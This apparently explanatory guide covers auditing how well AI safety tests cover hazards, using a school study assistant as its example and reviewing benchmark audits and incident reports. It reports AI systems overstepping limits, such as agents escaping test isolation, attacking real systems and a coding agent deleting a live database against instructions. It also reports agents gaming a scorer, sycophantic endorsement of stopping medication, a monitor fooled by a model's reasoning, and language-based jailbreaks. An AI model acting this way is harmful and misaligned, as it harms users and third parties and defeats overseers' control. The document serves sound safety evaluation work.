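1. Fix the list of hazards before looking at the tests. Someone who already has the tests in mind tends to write headings that the tests will fill.

2. Collect every test, including manual checks and any that the model's developer runs. For each one, record the product version, the language, the number of messages and sessions, whether the memory was on, and what result would stop a release.

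3. Map each test to the hazards it gives evidence about. Two people should do this separately, working from the actual prompts and scoring rules, because a "privacy test" may contain only one kind of privacy question. A language model can do the mapping if there are thousands of questions, but people must first label a sample to see how well the model agrees with them.

4. Grade the depth of the evidence for each hazard, *c*, from 0 to 1. A simple scale is 0 for no test, 0.5 for a test that leaves out an important form of the hazard or an important condition, and 1 for a test that covers the usual forms under the conditions that matter.

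5. Give each hazard a weight, *w*, for how much it matters. The people who set the weights shouldn't know the grades, or they may be tempted to shrink an embarrassing gap.

6. Report the overall coverage together with the name of every hazard that has no test and every grade the coders disagreed about.

Coders can seem to agree much more than they do, because most cells in a table of tests and hazards are empty. Suppose two people each mark eight of 100 cells as filled and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on about 85 by chance, and they marked only three of the same cells. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, kappa is only 0.32.

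### From 80% to 37%

Weighted coverage is

*C* = Σ *w* *c* / Σ *w*

Suppose the company audits the ten tests it first ran on the June version of the study assistant. It groups its hazards under ten headings and asks parents, teachers and staff to divide 100 points among the headings.

| Hazard | *w* | What the existing test leaves out | *c* | *wc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger builds up over several sessions and no helper knows | 25 | No test | 0 | 0 |
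| Pupil says outright that they are in danger and no helper knows | 20 | Whether the alert reaches the helpers' queue | 0.5 | 10 |
| Assistant encourages pupils to turn to it instead of to people | 15 | No test, only surveys | 0 | 0 |
| Pupil gets methods of self-harm | 10 | Misspelt requests | 0.5 | 5 |
| Someone else reads a pupil's notes | 10 | Shared tablets | 0.5 | 5 |
| Pupil gets sexual content | 5 | Nothing important | 1 | 5 |
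| Pupil gets advice on drugs or weapons | 5 | Nothing important | 1 | 5 |
| Assistant writes hate speech or taunts | 4 | Nothing important | 1 | 4 |
| Pupil learns a wrong method in maths or science | 4 | The working behind the answer | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pupil talks the assistant out of its rules | 2 | New jailbreaks | 0.5 | 1 |

Eight of the ten hazards have a test, so a plain count gives 80%. Grading the depth of the tests but weighting all hazards equally gives 55%. With the weights included, *C* is 37%, because the company has tested most thoroughly for the hazards that people worry about least.

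The plain count also depends on how the company groups hazards under headings. If it splits "drugs or weapons" and "hate speech or taunts" into two hazards each, 10 of 12 hazards have a test and the count rises to 83% without any new tests. Weighted coverage stays at 37% as long as the company also divides each original weight between the two new hazards.

The company can also use the table to choose its next test. Improving the sexual content test would not increase coverage. A test for signs of an eating disorder that appear over four sessions would cover one important form of the first hazard, raising that hazard's *c* to 0.5 and *C* to about 50%.

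### Setting the weights

The company shouldn't use severity scores from an FMEA as weights, because those scores only rank the hazards. Dividing 100 points among the hazards works better, since it makes people decide whether one hazard matters twice as much as another. If the company has already estimated the chance and size of each loss, it can multiply the two and use the result as the weight.

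How often a hazard comes up in real use matters too, as an example from Yu and colleagues shows. They took the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse on a benchmark, and multiplied it by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 80.6% of requests for sexual content. But requests about self-harm made up only 0.05% of real use, compared with 5.93% for sexual content. By this estimate, the model would fail to refuse a request about self-harm about once in 91,000 queries, and a request for sexual content about once in 87. (The paper's main table attaches the sexual content results to violence. These figures follow its appendix.)

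A school that used frequency alone would therefore give self-harm almost no weight, so it has to combine frequency with the size of the loss. WildChat's users also aren't a sample of pupils aged 13 to 17, so the company would do better to count requests in its own stored conversations.

### Known and unknown risks in 210 benchmarks

The largest published audit is Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by whether the field is aware of a risk and whether the field understands it.

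| What the benchmark does | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a known risk with preset triggers | 170 | Fixed prompts that tend to produce toxic language |
| Searches for new forms of a risk that people already expect | 33 | Software that keeps generating new jailbreaks |
| Takes up a documented problem that safety testing neglects | 5 | A model that fails on data unlike its training data |
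| Looks for behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | Many AI agents put together to see what they do |

Eighty-one percent of the benchmarks test for known risks in ways chosen beforehand, and so do all ten of the study assistant's June tests. Most of the benchmarks don't state which risks they leave out, so an auditor has to work out the gaps from the questions.

Part of the imbalance arises because a hazard must be known before somebody can write fixed tasks for it, so benchmarks for unforeseen behaviour will always be rare. The researchers also searched for papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, which would miss many open-ended red-teaming exercises. Sorting the benchmarks also required judgement, and one team member classified each benchmark while a second checked the result, which is weaker than having two people classify it separately.

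The figures are therefore good evidence that benchmarks mostly test for known problems, but weaker evidence about how much effort the whole field puts into finding new ones. Even without knowing the field's total effort, a company that tests only with benchmarks should assume that nobody is looking for new problems in its systems.

### What *Bench-2-CoP* found in 194,955 questions

*Bench-2-CoP* mapped individual questions, rather than whole benchmarks, to the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. It covered 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, and a question could count towards several categories.

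The mapping was too much work for people, so a language model did it. Experts first labelled 597 questions, and the researchers compared three models' labels with theirs. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
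| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

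On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 115,700 of the questions and would have dominated the results if they had not been averaged by benchmark.

The zeros are unlikely to come from mistakes by the model that did the mapping. If the benchmarks contained ten questions about evading oversight, and the model recognised such questions only half the time with independent errors, it would have about a one in 1,000 chance of missing all ten. The agreement figures don't help much here, because a sample of 597 questions would contain few or no examples of such rare categories. But the model would have to misunderstand the category altogether to miss many questions.

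The choice of benchmarks is a much bigger problem, because none of the six was built to test for dangerous capabilities. The researchers picked benchmarks that large developers commonly cite, plus a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam. They left out developers' own dangerous-capability tests and the confidential ones that outside evaluators such as METR run. They also left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although their own survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as using them.

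Some of the empty categories already had public tests, including two that appeared a few months before *Bench-2-CoP*. RepliBench, with 86 tasks, tests whether an AI agent can copy itself to other computers. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task while someone monitors it. People were therefore already testing for loss of control, but the zeros mean that a developer can't use good scores on MMLU or similar benchmarks as evidence about it, even if a system card reports many of them.

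Some of the large counts are less trustworthy than the zeros. About 88,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU. They count because a wrong answer to a factual question can be a hallucination, but the model may also just not know the answer. Another 9,502 questions supposedly test whether a model can handle images, sound and other media, but most only describe a picture or diagram in words. Most of the 813 misalignment questions come from philosophy exams, so they test whether a model knows ethical theories, not whether it acts on them.

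The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. This is the strangest result, and it is hard to believe because the benchmark is an academic exam made up of hard questions written by experts. The experts who checked the model's labels had labelled only 30 questions from this benchmark, so the model could easily have a good kappa overall and still be badly wrong here.

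Such errors grow when researchers add categories together. *Bench-2-CoP* reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, one of the EU Code's four fixed risks, because it counts hallucination and bias as part of that risk. Only 642 questions, about one in 300, directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception. The study assistant's company could make the same mistake by counting its maths test as evidence about whether the assistant misleads pupils.

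### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

AI agents can send emails, run programs and spend money, so they pose different hazards from a chatbot that only answers questions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) mapped 40 agent benchmarks to ten risks, distinguishing a benchmark's main target from a risk it only touches on.

Nine benchmarks mainly target the risks of several agents interacting, seven target memory and stored data, six target autonomy and control, and six target privacy. Five focus on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and another five focus on the misuse of tools. Four focus on deliberate misuse, four on misaligned goals, and three on the agent's surroundings. Almost all of the work on surroundings is about robots in homes. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness,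 which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords a request, but none mainly targets it.

The counts look fairly even apart from that zero, but the tests are narrow. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with restricted or imitation tools, and only one uses live systems. Twenty-four measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score on these. Only six test for dangers that start with the agent itself, such as scheming or resisting shutdown.

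The study assistant's company would miss its own memory problem if it saw seven benchmarks under "memory" and looked no further. Six of the seven are devoted to memory, and in all six the danger comes from malicious material that someone has planted. The study assistant's memory can cause harm without an attacker, by dropping a remark about skipping lunch. Li and colleagues describe a similar gap in agents that summarise their own history when it gets too long. The summary can lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and none of the benchmarks tests for this.

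Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the mapping. One author assigned the grades, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but they were given the author's grades, and most cells were empty. Anyone relying on a particular cell should read the benchmark itself. The zero for robustness is easier to trust because a single counterexample would disprove it.

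### Do the benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues also checked whether four of the benchmarks ranked 12 models from 2025 and 2026 similarly, running the models themselves or using published scores. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

Kendall's *W* measures agreement among rankings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the benchmarks' safety rankings of the models, *W* was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so there was no evidence that the benchmarks agreed. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

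Some disagreement between tests of different hazards is expected, because a model can refuse harmful requests and still follow hidden instructions. That is a good reason not to use a test of one hazard as a substitute for a test of another. The scores on the two prompt injection benchmarks are harder to explain. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent.

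The explanation that Li and colleagues give is that very capable agents follow every instruction, including the attacker's. They point out that models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's work settings, such as banking and travel. But the rankings would match just as well if the scores were upside down, with 100% meaning that the model resisted every attack. Among the 11 models with complete results, reversing the AgentDojo scores would make Grok 4.20 the least safe on all four benchmarks. It would also raise *W* for those models from about 0.2 to about 0.56, calculated from the published scores. (The starting value isn't exactly 0.10, probably because the published scores are rounded and many are tied.)

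None of this proves that the scores are reversed, which would require checking the original runs. Until then, the *W* of 0.10 is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict one another. InjecAgent could hardly have ranked the 11 models anyway, since ten scored 0% and the other scored 2%.

In an audit, a filled cell needs a closer look. AgentDojo and InjecAgent would both count as coverage of prompt injection, but a buyer who saw only one could reach the opposite conclusion from a buyer who saw only the other. Whether either test resembles attacks that have happened is a separate question.

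### Language, long conversations and several agents

A test can cover the right hazard and still leave out the conditions in which it occurs. The company can add these conditions to its table. If it splits each of its ten hazards by language (English or another) and length (one session or several), it gets 40 cells. Its June tests, which were all in English and each used a single session, cover eight of them.

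Language is the best documented of these gaps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 50 most relevant of about 1,500 papers. In one early experiment, translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's protections 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but later studies in the review found the same pattern.

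The review describes safety benchmarks covering 10, 12, 14 and 17 languages, although African languages have fewer benchmarks than most. Many benchmarks rely at least partly on questions translated from English, which miss harms that depend on local knowledge. For instance, a model answering in Hausa described toxic local products as safe, and no translated English question would have covered those products. A translated test should therefore usually get a *c* of 0.5, not 1.

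The study assistant's company supports only English, but pupils can still type in Polish or switch languages mid-sentence. In one experiment in the review, mixing languages within a prompt got past the protections of GPT-3.5 in 67% of cases and GPT-4 in 40%. The company should at least test whether the assistant notices another language and tells the pupil how to reach a person. A Polish speaker could write a few dozen test messages in an afternoon.

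Tests cover long conversations even less often. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of their 210 benchmarks test the model's answer to a single message in isolation. Li and colleagues found that none of the agent benchmarks systematically measures how safety changes over extended use. They cite a study in which agents' refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the agents were working with more than 100,000 tokens of text. They recommend testing each agent over at least ten sessions, compared with the four in the company's test.

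Tests of a single agent also reveal little about several agents working together. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which attacks on one coding benchmark succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator. In another experiment, agents leaked private information mostly in messages to one another, and auditors who checked only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations. The study assistant has only one model, but it also has an internal channel that pupils never see, its memory. A privacy test that covers only the assistant's answers won't detect information that shouldn't have been stored there.

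### How far to trust a coverage figure

*C* depends on which hazards are listed. If nobody had thought of dangers that build up over several sessions, the company's table would lack that row, and *C* would rise to 37 out of 75, or 49%, because the company had overlooked a hazard.

A list of hazards based on official documents can still leave some out. AIR 2024, a safety benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail, takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its developers mapped three earlier benchmarks onto those categories, and the most comprehensive covered 71% of them. These scores are useful for comparing the three benchmarks, but they wouldn't be any lower if the benchmarks missed a hazard that the governments and companies had all overlooked.

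*C* also doesn't depend on whether the assistant passed. A product that failed every test could have 100% coverage, so the company has to report the results separately. And if managers treat *C* as a target, the easiest way to raise it is to add shallow tests. Two such tests of the untested hazards would each have a *c* of 0.5 and raise the company's coverage from 37% to 57%, even if neither was good enough to affect a release. The names of the empty and half-empty rows are therefore more useful than the total.

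Outsiders can't see private tests, and this is the main limit on their audits. Reuel and colleagues faced the same limit when they scored developers' published reports. An audit of public tests can show what evidence the public has, but not how much testing takes place.

Suppose the developer that supplies the study assistant's model tells the assistant's company that it tests for emotional dependence but won't describe the test. The company could calculate *C* twice, with a *c* of 0 for that hazard and then with a *c* of 1, and report a range of 37% to 52%. It could also ask the developer for the number of sessions, the age of the simulated users and the result that would have stopped the release. If the developer won't answer these questions either, the company should plan as if the test didn't exist.

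## Comparing the tests with incidents that happened

A coverage audit compares tests with a list of hazards, so it can't reveal a hazard missing from the list. Incidents provide a separate check. After an AI system hurts someone, an analyst can ask whether any test before release could have shown the danger and, if so, why nobody acted on it.

### Coding an incident and sorting the miss

Suppose a pupil faints at school, and her parents then find three weeks of conversations in which the study assistant urged her to keep to a punishing timetable. The company could analyse the incident as follows.

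1. Record who suffered harm and what kind. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the system themselves. The analyst should therefore look beyond the user, for example to a classmate who copied the timetable.

2. Identify the trigger. It might be an attack, an innocent request or a change such as a new model version. Here it was a series of innocent messages about lunch, calories and revision.

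3. Identify every part that contributed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, look for causes in the system's design and training, in the circumstances of use, and in the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. In this case the memory dropped the remark about lunch, the filter judged each message alone, and the model never asked what the timetable involved.

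4. List the tests that the company ran on that version, with their conditions and results. The list should come from records made before the release, because people who know how things turned out may remember doubts they never expressed.

5. Decide why the tests didn't prevent the harm. Perhaps there was no test for the hazard. Perhaps there was one, but it ran under the wrong conditions. Or perhaps a test or a tester gave a warning and someone overruled it.

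6. Write a test that reproduces the failure on the version that failed. If that version passes, the test is no use for checking the repair.

The company missed the problem in the pupil's case because it tested under the wrong conditions. It tested whether the assistant alerts a helper about a pupil in danger, but only in single sessions with an empty memory. If a tester had noticed the problem and been overruled, the company would need to change who makes the decision, and a better test would achieve little.

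Outsiders often cannot complete the fourth step. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and seldom contain any of this. The best-documented cases are therefore the ones where the developer published its own account.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

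OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is detailed enough to work through. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that the model was behaving badly. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

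Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those days. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. In another, a user claimed to have stopped their medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. These individual reports show what kind of harm was possible, but not how common it was.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

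The company had several kinds of evidence before it released the update.

| Test | What it checked | Result | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good | Favoured release |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Could block release |
| Hands-on checks by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly off | Outweighed |
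| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage, compared with the old version | Users seemed to like it | Favoured release |

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious use, while sycophancy harms users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, but the company didn't check whether a new version complied. Georgetown Law points to public test sets for sycophancy, so a lack of methods doesn't fully explain the omission. Those test sets might still have missed some of the problem, because a test of whether a model agrees with users' opinions may not detect whether it encourages their anger.

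OpenAI also overruled a warning in this case. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Their doubts were vague, while the A/B results were numerical and favourable. But those results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings as one measure of whether users were better off. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test even if its answers are bad for people, a bias that the testers' impressions didn't share.

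The conditions of the A/B test were also wrong for detecting a harm that grows over time. The test involved real users, but OpenAI later said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes.

In hindsight the testers were right to be uneasy, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt that way about an update that turned out to be harmless. A company that stopped for every such feeling might never release anything. A less disruptive response is to turn the feeling into a quick test. Staff could have written conversations in which a user announces a reckless plan, run them on both versions, and counted how often each one endorsed the plan. If the old version did so 5% of the time and the new one 15%, testing each on about 140 conversations would have given staff an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

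After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. That October, it announced standard tests for emotional reliance.

In its account of the rollback, OpenAI doesn't say what sycophancy score would stop a release. Georgetown Law noted in a July 2025 brief that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. The brief's open questions included who had approved the update and what threshold it had to meet. To show that the process has changed, a later model's system card would therefore have to give results for sycophancy and emotional reliance and specify what results would have delayed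 the release.

### Failures without an attacker

In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Nobody had attacked the agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 events of many kinds involving AI agents and compares them with a benchmark. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and the researchers merged duplicate reports.

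| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone found and responsibly disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an attacker make up 19% of the records but 47% of those with real harm. The InjecAgent benchmark contains no such failures, because all 1,054 of its cases are prompt injections, made by combining 17 tools with 62 attacks. The cases cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. This match is approximate, because InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic test program and the researchers assigned its tools to the kinds of product they most resemble.

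There is a gap, but it is smaller than the 92 records suggest. The published counts imply that 44 of them concern robots and other physical machines that don't use generative AI, which nobody would expect InjecAgent to cover. In another ten, the agent did not take the harmful action itself. The remaining 38 are failures by generative AI agents acting without an attacker, and 34 of those caused real harm.

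Unsurprisingly, a benchmark for prompt injection contains only prompt injections. Kumar and colleagues mapped no other benchmark this way, so their result can't show how well agent benchmarks as a group match real incidents. They point out that AgentDojo's security cases also depend on an attacker and that AgentHarm tests harmful requests. A buyer who saw good scores on all three would still know little about whether an agent might delete a database on its own. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload, permissions, starting conditions and chances to recover from errors, without adding anything malicious. For example, a tester could forbid the agent to change a copy of a database, introduce a fault that deleting the data would appear to fix, and see what the agent does.

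The researchers disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits when existing tests look incomplete. Readers can easily check the main comparison against InjecAgent's cases, but they have to take the registry's labels more on trust. One person made or settled the labels, and a second reviewed them while seeing the first person's answers, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

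### Incidents involving children

The most relevant collection of incidents for a company that sells to schools is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,331 reported incidents, drawn from three public databases, in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. The researchers assigned each incident one main cause: how people or organisations deployed the system (779), misuse (297), the model's behaviour (196) or the handling of private data (59).

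Two people separately coded a sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement on causes, corrected for chance, was 0.67, which by convention is barely enough for tentative conclusions. One of the distinctions that caused the most trouble was between breaking the norms of a setting and breaking rules or regulations, but both count towards the 779. Another was between improper and malicious use, which both count as misuse. The totals for the four groups may therefore be more reliable than 0.67 suggests, though the study doesn't report agreement at that level.

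The title also makes a claim about benchmarks, but the study didn't test that claim. The researchers recorded each incident's date, cause, harms and source, but not which model was involved, who developed it or what tests it had passed. They did not match any incident to a benchmark. Some of the systems were not chatbots, such as a weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, so a chatbot benchmark would have been irrelevant to them. Jiao and colleagues argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm in a school. That is plausible, but to show this, they would have needed the test results of the systems that failed.

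Tests can also reveal some problems that are caused by deployment. In 2023 Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app that many teenagers use, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this as a failure of deployment, but *The Washington Post* exposed it by testing the chatbot, and Snap could have run a similar test before release.

Other cases called for a different kind of test, or for measures other than testing. A 14-year-old died by suicide after a relationship lasting several months with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. Jiao and colleagues point out that each message in such a relationship can look harmless on its own, so a test would have to cover long conversations. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The app's developer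 would have learned nothing new from testing, because the app was meant to make such images. Preventing that harm requires restrictions on the app and action by schools and the police.

To judge what tests miss, someone would have to sort the 779 incidents by whether a realistic test could have revealed the failure. The study assistant's company could do this for the few dozen incidents involving products most like its own and write tests based on them.

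Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tried a simple version of that last step by having a language model write five harmful requests based on each of 13 incidents from education. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, flagged only 48% to 51% of the 65 requests as unsafe. But 37 of the requests concerned academic dishonesty, such as finding a way to cheat in a maths test, and a general safety filter may have no reason to block those. The requests also include only what a pupil might have typed, not the memory, the earlier conversation or the school's response. The method is an easy way to begin if someone who works with teenagers checks the requests and adds the missing circumstances.

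Kong also found that most of the 90 relevant incidents fit categories that child safety experts had already listed. Incidents may therefore be more useful for showing how a familiar hazard arises than for revealing a new category.

### When the test itself causes harm

In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that AI agents had acted against real people or systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to measure the models' hacking ability, often so that developers could choose safeguards before release.

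| Tester | What happened | How agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | They broke out of an isolated environment |
| Anthropic | Seven runs, in four incidents, led to unauthorised access to real systems | A mistake left the internet connected |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | The testers had given them internet access |

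METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI incident. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were worried about a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

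METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access for the investigation, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable, so their counts are better treated as estimates.

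Anthropic changed its mind about what caused its incidents. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they often described the real systems as simulated. Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Its model Claude Mythos 5, which had published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, generally kept attacking when the evidence made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

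The July report had already found some fault with the models. It said that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. But an analyst who relied on that report in August would probably have coded the test environment as the main failing part. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident monitor, gives the misconfigured environment as the cause. An analyst should date each code and revisit it when an investigation ends.

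Anthropic already knew of the hazard, because earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning. Its tests missed the problem because it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour in the real world.

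The incident at the UK's AISI shows that such incidents can happen without an accidental connection. In a summary of its report, AISI says it noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering what the agents had done. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI has found no resulting harm. It is adding live monitoring and finer control over network access, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

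A test of dangerous capabilities often runs without the usual safeguards, so preventing harm depends mostly on the test environment. The environment needs its own hazard analysis, and one of the first hazards listed should be that an agent under test can affect outside systems. Before each run, the tester should check the isolation from inside the environment, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the agent which systems it may touch. During the run, someone who can stop it should be watching. An impossible task would ordinarily just spoil a measurement, but at OpenAI it gave many agents a reason to look for a way around the rules.

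Monitors need testing too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Testing the study assistant can do harm even though the assistant can't hack anyone. If the company sends 200 scripted cases of pupils in danger through the real hand-off to helpers, a helper may phone a school about a child who doesn't exist while a real pupil waits in the queue. The helpers' software should mark test alerts clearly, but the assistant should not be able to see the mark, because it might then behave differently during tests.

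### What incident records leave out

Incident records rarely show how often something goes wrong, because they usually don't include how many times people used the system. Even when that number is known, the resulting rate can mislead. By the end of July, Anthropic had found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In the exercise that recreated the conditions of one incident, Mythos 5 behaved harmfully about four times in five. Neither figure measures the risk in ordinary use, because the first includes many runs in which nothing prompted the model to leave the exercise, and the second comes from an exercise Anthropic designed to provoke the behaviour.

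Comparisons within a database can mislead in the same way. Among the registry's records of generative AI agents that acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. Most of the records about assistants came from researchers who had reported a flaw before anyone suffered harm, so the gap doesn't by itself show that autonomy is dangerous. In the full registry, once Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of sources, the shares were 45% and 42%.

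A database's contents also depend on who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied the largest group of those records, and excluding that group raises the overall share with real harm from 24% to 31%. The children's incidents come mostly from English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, and none includes a child's own account. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of these 1,331 incidents. Li and colleagues left that monitor out of their study of 499 incidents because it collects cases automatically and its definition of an incident is broader than those of the two databases they used.

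Definitions differ most over near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the AI Incident Database accepts events that almost caused harm, while the definitions used by the OECD and the EU's AI Act mainly require harm to have happened. Suppose the study assistant's alerts fail for a weekend when no pupil is in danger. A strict definition wouldn't count this as an incident, but the company has still learned what it needs to test. It should keep its own record of near misses, and it shouldn't rely on software to find them all. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

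The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how many people they affected, because the registry records each event once, whether it harmed one person or thousands. An update that reached hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users would count the same as one deleted database.

Slow harms are the most serious omission. Li and colleagues point out that their databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that accumulates over months seldom appears. Jiao and colleagues expect their collection to undercount emotional dependence and subtle persuasion for the same reason, although it does include 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use. Most safety benchmarks have a similar weakness because they score one answer at a time. If a hazard is missing from both the incident records and the tests, comparing them will make it seem rare. The study assistant's company should therefore keep surveying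 pupils about emotional dependence even if no database contains a case like theirs.

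## Searching for hazards nobody listed and estimating how many remain

Besides learning from incidents, a company can look for missing hazards before release by letting people or software explore the system without a fixed list of tests. It can then estimate statistically how much the search missed, but the estimates depend on assumptions that often don't hold in AI testing.

### Open-ended red teaming

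An open-ended exercise needs a working copy of the system, with realistic tools and data, and a varied group of people who may try whatever they like. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers tried to break six AI agents. Each agent had a virtual computer, a memory, an email account and a chat channel. The researchers impersonated the agents' owners, tried to exhaust the agents' resources and planted instructions in material the agents would read. They wrote up eleven cases of failure.

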